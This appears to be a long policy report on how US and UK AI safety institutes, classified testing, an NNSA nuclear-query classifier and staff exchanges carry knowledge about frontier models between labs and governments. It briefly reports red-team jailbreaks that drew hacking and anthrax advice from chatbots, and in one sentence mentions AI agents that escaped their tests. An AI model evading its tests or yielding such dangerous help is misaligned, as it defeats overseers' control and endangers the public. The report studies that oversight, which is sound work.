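Accounts conflict on what the labs withhold. According to The New York Times, UK AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created. The institute claims on its website to have "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if "development approaches" covers safeguards and testing methods, which labs have shared, but not training recipes. The website is partly an advertisement for the institute, so the newspaper's more specific account is safer to rely on.

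An institute can measure a jump in ability between two models, but unless it knows how the lab trained them, it can't easily tell whether the next model will improve as much. The lab knows whether the jump came from a new training method, which may work again at a larger scale, or from fixing a single weakness, which may not produce another gain.

### CAISI in 2026

CAISI's troubles in 2026 began with a dispute over who should control it. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, and Chris Fall took over. At about the same time, according to a senior Commerce official cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the centre. If that is accurate, Cairncross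 was invited to help manage CAISI months before the move that made news in October.

By May the dispute had spread. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, reported that Commerce officials were fighting national security aides over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models. One source called it a "knife fight". The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a third camp, which wanted to protect the industry from regulation.

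During this dispute, the announcement of CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. By 11 May, six days after the announcement was published, its link led to an error page, and later to CAISI's home page (Rozen, 2026, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal. The timing fits the dispute but doesn't prove a connection, and nothing suggests that the agreements lapsed.

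The president signed the June 2026 order on 2 June. A week later, news broke that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Gizmodo, which also called the June order a victory for him and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. On 18 June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash between Cairncross and Bessent.

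CAISI has continued to publish some research since the instruction, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it had stopped. NIST lists several later publications, including assessments of three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. It lists no new assessment devoted to an American frontier model, and the reports on Chinese models include American ones only for comparison. The public can therefore learn how far Chinese models lag in hacking, but not what CAISI finds when it tests new American models before release.

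The reports on Chinese models may also have become narrower. In August, Representative Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department why CAISI no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda in those models. Khanna (2026) noted that the administration, in its AI plan, had told the centre to study the subject and publish as appropriate.

Fall resigned in July, after three months as director. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Khanna's letter, citing public reporting, instead described Fall as ousted by the White House. There was still no permanent director in November, and Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, was doing both jobs.

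In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November, ABC News reported, citing two former officials, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It is unclear whether the whole centre now reports to the White House or only its most senior people do.

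### Influence and independence

A White House official told The Information, which broke the story of the move, that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to the administration's decisions on AI. Others hope the move will give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

CAISI's experience in June supports this argument. It seems to have tested the technology only days before the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. According to Transformer, CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the decision, which came out of a contest between senior officials, advisers and business leaders with access to the president. CAISI lacked influence even though it was part of the department that issued the order, and a position closer to the president might have helped.

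Critics worry that White House officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. They have good reason to worry about this arrangement, since Cairncross had already helped to stop CAISI's reports. The administration has also promised American dominance in AI, so it may not want its own testers to publicise the faults of American models.

But CAISI had little formal independence to lose. Its official tasks include guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, which is in tension with examining that technology for danger. Politicians had also used its findings before the move. When CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, Lutnick announced in a statement published by NIST that the report showed "American AI dominates". The secretary's slogan oversimplified a technical comparison, though the evaluation did find that DeepSeek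 lagged.

The British example suggests that an institute can work closely with political leaders and still publish. Leung advises the prime minister while UK AISI continues to publish results for named American models. Permanent leadership can't explain the whole difference between UK AISI and CAISI, because UK AISI also has only an interim director. It matters more that UK AISI kept its budget, its staff and its freedom to publish when one of its leaders gained a second job. The American plan takes three senior people out of a much smaller organisation and puts them under officials who restricted its publications. That will probably help those three reach decision-makers, but it does little for outsiders who relied on CAISI's reports.

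Congress could protect the centre by writing its tasks into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would do this and raise CAISI's funding to $20 million. It would also order a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Members of both parties support CAISI's public role. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios that CAISI should work alongside the NSA and publish where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models (Budd, 2026).

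### Effects on decisions

Institutes have changed how labs protect their products. The repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2025 are the best-documented examples, and the work has continued. Xander Davies, who leads the UK AISI team that simulates attacks, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and report back. The team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

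According to Transformer, OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, a related model, list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found flaws too and reported them privately.

Repairing a filter is a smaller decision than delaying a launch, and none of these accounts describes a lab that postponed or cancelled a release because of an institute's findings. The public record doesn't show whether the institutes never found anything serious enough, the labs could always repair the problem in time, or the institutes lacked the influence to stop a launch.

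There is less evidence that the institutes influence governments. CAISI played only a minor part in the administration's decision to delay and then approve GPT-5.6, and in the action against Anthropic. In Britain, security experts widely cited UK AISI's findings on Mythos. Transformer credits the institute with more influence across government than CAISI has, including on regulators. When an MP asked in May 2026 about the government's contact with frontier labs and possible changes to a cyber security bill, the minister began by praising the institute, according to Westminster Brief. This praise shows that ministers value the institute, but not that a finding changed the bill or any other decision. Much of the advice is private, so the institute's influence could be larger than outsiders can see.

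Institutes can also gain influence by publishing their reports, because members of Congress can use them to question the executive, which they can't do with reports that stay inside the government. Three weeks after the report on Kimi K3 appeared, Khanna wrote a letter that quoted its finding that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks, and asked how the Commerce Department would respond. Budd cited CAISI's reports on DeepSeek in a similar letter. Neither letter proves that policy changed.

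### Voluntary access

An institute that tests only with a lab's consent has a reason to avoid offending the lab. If it publishes a damaging report, the lab could delay access to the next model, share fewer documents or insist on stricter confidentiality. The institute might soften its wording or choose a less embarrassing example, even if no one asks it to.

Some of what UK AISI does is consistent with this. It keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. It has said it found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, which is alarming but doesn't help a customer choose between products. When its staff showed The New York Times how to extract instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot, the newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot, for safety reasons.

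The decision not to name the product could be explained by safety alone, since naming it would have told readers where to try the same attack. But outsiders often can't tell whether an institute is being cautious or deferring to the lab, because it would publish the same things in either case. One way to show the difference would be for the institute to publish its full findings after the lab has fixed the fault, when the details are less dangerous.

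CAISI's record also doesn't settle whether dependence on labs softens its reports. It has published frank assessments of Chinese models, whose developers have no testing agreement with it to withdraw from, but little about unreleased American ones. Dependence on labs could explain the difference, but so could the US government's competition with China and, after June 2026, the instructions CAISI was under. The clearest known case of suppressed findings is the June halt, which came from the White House. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

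Defenders of voluntary testing answer that labs need the institutes too. According to Hersey, British officials said in 2024 that companies came forward because the institute was "world leading". A lab that refused would lose access to skilled testers who do not work for a competitor, and might have to explain its refusal to ministers. Davies described the relationship as cooperative: "They actually strengthen their system with us." On this view, labs share information with an institute they trust that they would hold back from a regulator. The institute has also tried to limit personal conflicts of interest. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining.

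The answer is convincing for security flaws, which a lab wants to find before criminals do. It is less convincing for findings that would delay a profitable launch or reveal that a lab had misled the public, because the lab's interests then differ from the institute's. The institute can't offer a fix that makes up for the harm to the lab, and the lab controls access to its next model.

British officials have seen limits in the voluntary system. In 2024 they wanted to test models from more companies, and legislation promised at the time would have made that easier. Nearly two years later, still no law provided for this testing. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported in August that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary approach but would not rule out a law.

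## What can classified briefings and classified testing convey?

Some facts about frontier models are too sensitive for a published report or an ordinary meeting. A lab may hesitate to email officials the details of an attack its model invented, and a nuclear weapons laboratory can't openly tell a company which questions about bomb design worry it most. Classified channels let labs and officials discuss these details, but few people can take part, and outsiders can rarely check the conclusions.

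### Clearances, secure rooms and need-to-know

The main US classification rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. It sets three levels, based on the harm that disclosure could do to national security: confidential for damage, secret for serious damage and top secret for exceptionally grave damage. Only the president, the vice president and officials with delegated authority can decide to classify something in the first place.

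To receive classified information, a person needs a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know, meaning that their government work requires that particular information. An NSA analyst with the highest clearance, for example, has no right to look at a nuclear weapon design out of curiosity. Discussions of the most sensitive material take place in specially built rooms, and visitors leave their phones outside. A company that wants to store classified documents on its premises also needs a facility clearance, which an agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor. Britain has similar rules, with "developed vetting" for people who regularly handle top-secret material.

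A lab's employees can describe their unclassified work to officials without a security clearance, but they need one to receive classified information in return. If a lab has no cleared staff, it can report that its model has found a weakness, but the NSA can't tell the lab whether the agency already knew about the weakness or whether a foreign intelligence service is using it.

### When a company's own discovery becomes sensitive

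Under the 2009 order, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, so they normally can't classify a discovery that a lab makes with its own staff and computers. An agency can classify its notes from a briefing and its own assessment of the discovery, but that doesn't give it control over the lab's work.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about nuclear weapon design, no matter who produces it, a principle often called "born secret". Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an applicant to keep a privately made invention secret if a defence agency asks. In 1978, it imposed such an order on a cipher device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and lifted it after protests. A lab that never applies for a patent avoids this law. The government can also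 use export controls, as it did against two Anthropic models in June 2026, or require secrecy in a contract. If none of these options applies, officials have to persuade the lab to keep the information secret.

### Who chooses the questions

In a briefing, the lab decides what to present, so the briefing can be accurate and still leave out what officials most need to know. In July 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman planned to brief the administration and members of Congress on the company's next family of models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, did not describe the meetings as classified, but they show how a lab can set the agenda. OpenAI's head of public affairs, Chris Lehane, said part of the meetings would cover what the models meant for work. He also argued for a review process that would get OpenAI's leading models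 to cybersecurity specialists. Officials were writing the rules for such reviews at the time, and the company about to brief them had a stake in those rules.

In classified testing, the government chooses the questions and can use material that the lab has never seen. For example, however well Anthropic knew Mythos, only the government could arrange for the model to look for flaws in classified US systems.

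Classified questions are hard to ask because a question typed into a model on the lab's computers leaves the government's control. Either the model has to run on computers approved for classified work, which may give the government a copy of its weights, or the tester has to reword the question until it is no longer classified. Rewording can remove the detail that made the question worth asking.

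CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, so it needs other agencies for classified testing. It chairs the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the Commerce Department announced in November 2024. The founding members included the NSA, CISA, the National Institutes of Health and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. Members share expertise and equipment, develop tests and jointly assess nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and military risks. Through the taskforce, a weapons designer can help judge a model's answers without CAISI's staff having to learn weapons design. The members have published few results.

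The NSA's AI Security Center deals more directly with companies. According to Horizon, a presidential memorandum that accompanied the June 2026 order directed the centre to form partnerships with willing companies to protect their technology. The partnerships can include joint exercises in attacking AI systems, help with vetting employees and work on securing data centres. The centre also works with CAISI on evaluations. It can therefore give a lab something in return for information, such as advice on foreign spies who want to steal its models.

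The classified cyber benchmark behind the June 2026 order is the most formal part of the system. The agencies choose how much to tell the developer, so a lab could learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning which tasks put it over. That would make it hard for the lab to dispute the result or fix the problem. Horizon notes that OpenAI and others in the industry argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluating.

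### The nuclear-weapons filter

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, began working with Anthropic in April 2024. Anthropic provided a version of Claude in a top-secret computing environment, where NNSA specialists could ask questions they could not have typed into the public product.

The two organisations then built a filter, which Anthropic described in August 2025. The NNSA listed signs that distinguish a conversation about developing a nuclear weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's engineers read it. The engineers turned the list into a classifier and tried it on hundreds of invented prompts. NNSA specialists compared the classifier's labels with their own judgment, and the engineers refined it. Because the prompts were invented, Anthropic did not have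 to give the government its customers' conversations.

Anthropic reported that the filter was 96% accurate in preliminary tests, catching 94.8% of the weapons-related queries and wrongly flagging none of the harmless ones. These figures are compatible if about three-quarters of the test prompts were dangerous. In ordinary use, almost every nuclear question is innocent, so even a low false-alarm rate could produce more false alarms than correct flags. Even if a filter flagged none of 100 harmless test prompts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

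The filter raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on some of Claude's real traffic. News from the Middle East had led more people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the filter flagged some of their harmless conversations. A further step, which reviewed flagged conversations together, identified these as benign. The filter also caught test attacks by Anthropic employees who did not know it was running.

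The engineers never needed a bomb design. The NNSA drew on its secret expertise to give them a way to recognise dangerous questions, which they built into software that handles customers' conversations. Anthropic also planned to share the approach with other labs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

Outsiders can't judge how good the list is, because publishing it would help people evade the filter. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in Wired in October 2025 that if Anthropic never trained Claude on sensitive nuclear material, a reassuring test may show only that the model lacked the knowledge, not that the testers asked the right questions. This is hard to settle because the NNSA can't publish its questions or the answers it would count as dangerous.

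### The cryptographic discoveries of 2026

The most dangerous knowledge involved in the nuclear filter came from the government, but in late 2026 such knowledge came from the labs. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they existed before anyone noticed them. The companies had promptly reported them to the US government.

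*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that officials had known about the labs' progress for months. In private talks in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The labs had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

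The administration then asked the labs to pause. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had also wanted to limit further research to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency, according to Faisal's (2026) *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei could not establish whether all the labs had paused, but two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three had, and that Google's cryptography research had nearly stopped in November. One of the sources said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The Jerusalem Post carried the Reuters story on 7 December as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

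Anthropic and OpenAI didn't mention a pause in their joint statement. They even cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But they also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop attacks. The statement doesn't disprove the reports, because a company could pause one line of research while opposing a general slowdown.

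On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director publicly announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The same day, the NSA alone called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

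The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so a weakness that nobody can use today could still expose a message that must stay secret for twenty years.

The NSA told operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The labs' discoveries do not affect the US post-quantum standards. But the agency did not name the weak systems, and many people drew the wrong conclusions. Anthropic had published research days earlier on lattice cryptography, the basis of some of those standards, and Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the warning referred to it. The companies ruled that out three days later. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) quoted experts who saw no evidence that AI had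 cracked modern encryption. Reuters reported that Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the warning.

Reporters learned about the pauses, but the channel protected the most important secret, the mathematics, which no account has revealed. The companies are withholding their methods and even the exact dates of the discoveries.

The NSA has shown AI companies proposals for firmer rules, according to Reuters. These would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether they would be formal requirements or how they would be enforced. The proposals would set the strictest US limits on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control many advanced encryption programs. Altman defended the government's right to decide "who sees what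 when" in this field, calling encryption a special case.

A first look would put the NSA in an awkward position, because the agency both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, and it might want to use a weakness before anyone repaired it. In this case it seems to have put defence first, since VandeHei reports that it warned the public sooner than the companies had expected. An outsider could not tell whether the agency had kept another discovery for itself.

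### Who is left out

US security clearances are generally limited to citizens. Foreign nationals can receive limited access in rare cases, but not to top-secret information. These rules exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022, found that 38% of the top researchers at US institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree doesn't prove citizenship, and the study covered universities as well as companies, but the figures show how international the field is.

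A lab can send a cleared security manager to a classified meeting instead of the researcher who did the work. The manager may be unable to answer a technical question and may not be allowed to tell the researcher what was asked. If the NSA's proposed rule applied to all sensitive cryptography work, a foreign mathematician could lose permission to continue research they had begun.

Clearing more people takes time. In early 2025, a typical top-secret clearance took around eight months, long enough for a lab to release several new models. Officials could start clearing someone before they need that person's help, but they would have to guess which researcher will make the next important discovery.

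Need-to-know rules also restrict sharing within the government. An NSA official who knows which cryptographic system is weak can't explain it to an uncleared colleague who advises hospitals on replacing their software. Agencies partly solve this by issuing unclassified instructions based on what they know. In its December guidance, the NSA tells operators to find and remove several encryption methods without saying that any of them has been broken, Matishak and Martin report. It also suggests larger versions of some established methods as a stopgap. An engineer can follow these instructions without knowing the secret, but a hospital that can afford to replace only one system this year has no way to tell which is most urgent.

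The same secrecy prevents independent checks. Scientists normally test a claim by repeating the work, but here only the labs and a few officials have seen the work. Anthropic published hashes for many of the software flaws that Mythos found, but the joint statement includes none for the cryptographic weaknesses. A hash would make it harder for a lab or an agency to change its story later, though it would not prove the claim immediately.

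### What legislators hear

Members of Congress do not need clearances, because their office entitles them to receive classified information. In practice, the executive branch tells the intelligence committees much more than it tells other members. Congressional staff do need clearances, so a member may leave a classified briefing with no adviser who is cleared to discuss it. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, heard about the Mythos tests directly from the head of the NSA, but most members had no such source.

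Many lawmakers have had to rely on public statements and letters. House Democrats questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that escaped their tests only after the companies had disclosed the incidents, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that lawmakers criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" approach in August, while the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators were still asking in October how much influence the industry had over the unpublished testing framework. That framework is not classified, so the lack of clearances doesn't explain why they had to ask.

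In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed an AI safety caucus. They want developers, independent experts and officials to brief them and help them respond quickly to security incidents (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). This could spread knowledge beyond the intelligence committees. But a caucus is informal and cannot compel testimony, so it will hear only what its guests agree to share. Hearing from independent experts as well as developers should make omissions easier to notice.

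### Decisions that followed

The cryptography disclosures are the best evidence that private briefings can change what a government does. Without the disclosures, the NSA would have had little reason to issue its warning or ask for a pause, unless it had made the same discoveries itself. Anthropic and OpenAI also moved up the date for replacing their own cryptography, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

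The effect on everyone else is less clear. A June 2026 order had already required agencies to protect their most important systems with post-quantum cryptography by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use, and finish the move by 2035. After the December warning, NIST considered retiring older methods sooner, and Google announced that Chrome would phase some out, according to *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026). Some former government experts saw these moves as preparation for an uncertain future, not a response to a serious break. The briefings probably sped up a change that was already under way.

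Decisions are harder to trace to classified tests. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI made significant changes to GPT-5.6 at the government's request before releasing it, but does not say which test, if any, prompted them. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows. VandeHei does not name the models or explain the grounds for these decisions. If this account is right, classified testing already works as a form of regulation whose rulings only the government and the affected companies can see.

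## What knowledge moves with people on secondment or exchange?

Know-how is hard to write down, so governments borrow or hire lab staff, or ask them for part-time advice. Labs also recruit officials, who bring what they learned in government.

### Five arrangements

In a secondment, the employer expects the person back. People sometimes use the word for other moves, such as a permanent change of job. The type of move affects who pays, whose instructions the person follows and which secrets are at risk.

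| Arrangement | Who usually pays | Whom the person answers to | What reaches the government | What reaches the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment from a lab | The lab, sometimes with a government contribution | A government manager, though the lab still controls their career | Current know-how, plus any secrets the lab agrees to share | Officials' plans and tests, once the person returns |
| Secondment to a lab | The government | A lab manager day to day | What the official saw, within the limits of the lab's confidentiality terms | Officials' worries and test methods, possibly rivals' secrets |
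| Permanent hire from a lab | The government | The government | Skill and judgment, but not secrets the person promised to keep | Little, unless the person goes back |
| Part-time adviser or reservist | The government, the outside employer or nobody | The government on duty, the employer the rest of the time | Current know-how, except on the employer's own affairs | Officials' plans, each time the person returns to work |
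| Official who leaves for a lab | The lab | The lab | Almost nothing | How ministers make decisions, possibly rivals' secrets |

Staff seconded from a lab bring a government the most current knowledge. Rival labs also have the most reason to fear this arrangement, because a secondee at CAISI or UK AISI could see test results for those labs' unreleased models. A permanent hire has less divided loyalties but older knowledge. For example, a researcher who left Anthropic in 2025 never worked with Mythos.

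There are few public examples of officials posted to a frontier lab. A UK AISI tester working inside a lab might see how the lab trains its models, which labs reportedly do not share with the institute. But the lab would decide what the tester could see, and it might learn from the tester which tests the institute was planning.

### American hiring routes

None of the main US routes for bringing outside experts into government was designed for borrowing them from a lab at short notice. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares three of these routes for use in a crisis.

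The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities, non-profit organisations and federally funded research centres. The agency and the lender can split the salary as they like, so a borrowed expert may cost the government nothing. A posting lasts up to two years and can be extended once, by up to two more. The expert can lead a project but can't supervise federal employees.

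For-profit companies can't take part, and this includes public benefit corporations such as Anthropic. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy thought OpenAI might qualify, depending on whether its non-profit or for-profit part employs the person. Anthropic could not lend CAISI the engineers who built its internal monitoring system, though METR could probably lend the researcher who spent three weeks attacking it.

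Agencies can also appoint outside experts and consultants, whoever employs them. An expert from a lab can turn down government pay and keep the lab's salary. But outside experts can't make final policy decisions, fill in during a staff shortage or do work the agency's regular employees already do. Evaluating frontier models is regular work at CAISI, so a lab's evaluator could probably advise on a new kind of test but not join the team to run the usual ones.

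Schedule A is a set of hiring categories that skip the usual competitive examination. One covers any "critical hiring need", but only for 30 days, which can be extended once by another 30. Another lets university faculty work up to 130 days a year, and a third covers exchange programmes with industry, which can last four years. Schedule A is the easiest route to adapt to AI because the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, can add categories without asking Congress. However, it has no arrangement for sharing the cost, and the government pays its ordinary salaries.

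All three routes are slow. Borrowing someone under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act typically takes three to six months, and Schedule A hiring usually takes weeks or months. Agencies could save time by signing agreements before a crisis and calling people in when they need them. But the lending organization can end a posting under the Act at any time, and a research group may need its best security experts back at the same time the government does.

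An agency can designate a short-term appointee as a "special government employee" if it expects the person to work no more than 130 days in a year. Unlike ordinary federal employees, special employees can collect an outside salary while the government pays them. They face somewhat looser ethics rules, but the main criminal law on conflicts of interest still applies.

A separate law lets the Defense Department exchange employees with private companies. A company keeps paying any employee it lends, and the law bars that employee from seeing trade secrets or other non-public information that would be commercially valuable to the company. This protects rival labs, but an institute that tests several labs' models would have to hide much of its work from such a person. CAISI is in the Commerce Department, so it can't use this law.

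OPM's Tech Force is closer to ordinary recruitment. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a two-year programme that sends teams of software engineers into agencies, in partnership with companies including OpenAI and Meta. OPM lists Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security among the many departments taking part. Defense One (2026) reported in February that the programme seeks 1,000 early-career technologists, after more than 19,500 technology, data and telecommunications employees left the federal government in 2025. These recruits could fix an agency's software, but few people at the start of their careers know how a lab trains or tests its newest model.

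In June 2025, the Army Reserve commissioned four senior technologists as lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201. They were Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, Bob McGrew, its former chief research officer, and one executive each from Meta and Palantir. Reserve officers follow Army orders on duty and can keep their civilian jobs. Executives can explain what their company plans to build and how quickly it could deliver, but they are less useful than engineers for running tests. They also have larger conflicts of interest, because OpenAI, Meta and Palantir all do business with the Defense Department.

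### The Strategic Reserve

On 5 June 2026, three days after signing the order on model testing, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people outside government who would support federal work on AI and national security when needed. OPM could meet the 3 October deadline by starting work, without recruiting anyone.

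The reserve does not appear to exist yet. On 1 December, OPM briefly published a draft recruitment website. Dagens' *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (2026) summarises a report by The Washington Sun, which obtained screenshots. An OPM spokesperson told the Sun that staff had published the draft by mistake, but that it reflected the president's order.

According to the draft, volunteers would keep their day jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies, helping federal leaders understand where advanced models are reliable and where they fail. Applicants would need US citizenship and a security clearance. Volunteers would probably become special government employees, and officials said volunteers would never advise on matters tied to their own employers. OPM was still working out the conflict-of-interest rules with federal ethics officials.

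The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had recommended a more demanding version, with a pool of experts who already had clearances, trained together regularly, and had pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. If a new kind of attack hit several companies at once, a lab would want to keep its security staff, and a volunteer without legal job protection might not feel free to leave.

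Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists told the Sun that the government needs more than a temporary "band aid" of outside advisers. Skilled staff inside an agency have to notice a problem before anyone can call in a reservist to explain it. CISA, one of the agencies most likely to notice such a problem, has lost many of its staff.

### Lab staff in government

Collin Burns had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and, most recently, at Anthropic, experience that is hard to get through any of these routes. The Commerce Department chose him to direct CAISI in April 2026, and he held the post for four days.

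Accounts of Burns's removal differ. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that he left at the government's request after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. The Commerce Department said Burns was still going through onboarding when it selected Chris Fall instead (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

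The timing fits both accounts, since most people have barely started work by their fourth day. But only the Post's account explains why the department would change its mind so quickly. Neither account mentions a breach of ethics rules, a shareholding or a mishandled secret. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, so he knew how to manage government research, but CAISI lost a director who had recently worked inside two of the labs it tests.

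The affair may also put off other candidates. A lab researcher who moves to CAISI gives up a large salary, and Burns's experience suggests that they can lose the new job within a week just because of where they used to work.

Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, made a similar move and stayed in government. She worked on AI governance at OpenAI before joining the government's AI taskforce in 2023. The taskforce became the institute, and since 2025 she has also advised the prime minister. OpenAI has replaced its models several times since she left, so what she remembers of their design is probably of little use. Her sense of how a lab makes decisions is likely to have stayed useful for longer. Her knowledge of current models comes from the institute's own tests.

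Britain has also taken staff from organisations that do not train frontier models. According to openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, the Tony Blair Institute and the Ellison Institute of Technology sent senior staff to the technology department, which develops AI policy. Faculty, a British AI company with links to the Blair institute, also placed an employee there. In one case, the Blair institute hired a senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then seconded that person straight back to the same job.

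The civil servant had a new employer, though their daily work may hardly have changed. Britain has rules to stop former officials from lobbying their old colleagues, but an official who still works in the same building has no need to lobby them. openDemocracy called the arrangement a potential loophole in those rules.

These organisations had few lab secrets to bring, so the main risk was that government plans would leak. Early knowledge of where Britain wanted data centres would be useful even to a company that is not a lab, such as Oracle, which builds them for OpenAI. Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison founded the Ellison Institute and is a major donor to Blair's institute. openDemocracy did not report that anyone passed on such information.

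### Officials who leave for labs

A number of people who know how the British government works have moved to Anthropic. Former ministers and senior officials had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments before taking an outside job. The committee's *Advice Letter* of 24 June 2025 covers a paid post in external affairs at Anthropic for Liam Booth-Smith, Rishi Sunak's former chief of staff in Downing Street. Sunak later applied to become a senior adviser to the company.

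According to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, Sunak had last had access to government information 14 months earlier, and the Cabinet Office knew of nothing specific that would give Anthropic an unfair advantage. But the committee found it hard to show that everything he had learned was obsolete, and it thought people could reasonably worry that Anthropic would gain unfair access to the government. Sunak confirmed that he would not advise on specific UK policy matters.

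A technical secret can lose much of its value in fourteen months. For example, a weakness in a 2024 model's filters is unlikely to help anyone attack a 2026 model. Knowledge of how the Treasury argues, or which officials a minister trusts, stays useful for longer. Sunak founded what became UK AISI, so he also knows what British officials wanted from the labs when they designed the institute.

Matt Clifford's government and company roles overlapped. He had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, since July 2022. He also became the prime minister's unpaid AI Opportunities Adviser. Clark (2025) told Parliament in a ministerial answer, *Matt Clifford*, that Clifford reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Clifford had declared his outside interests and agreed on precautions with the technology department's most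 senior civil servant.

Outsiders could learn little about how large those conflicts were. In response to a Freedom of Information request about his earlier work leading the review behind Britain's AI action plan, the UK government said it had no count of the conflicts identified. A count would have revealed little about their size, but its absence made independent scrutiny harder.

Clifford left the adviser post in 2025 and kept the ARIA chair. According to The Stack, he announced on 2 September 2026 that he was joining Anthropic as managing director for international affairs, to lead its work with governments outside North America. He intended to stay at ARIA.

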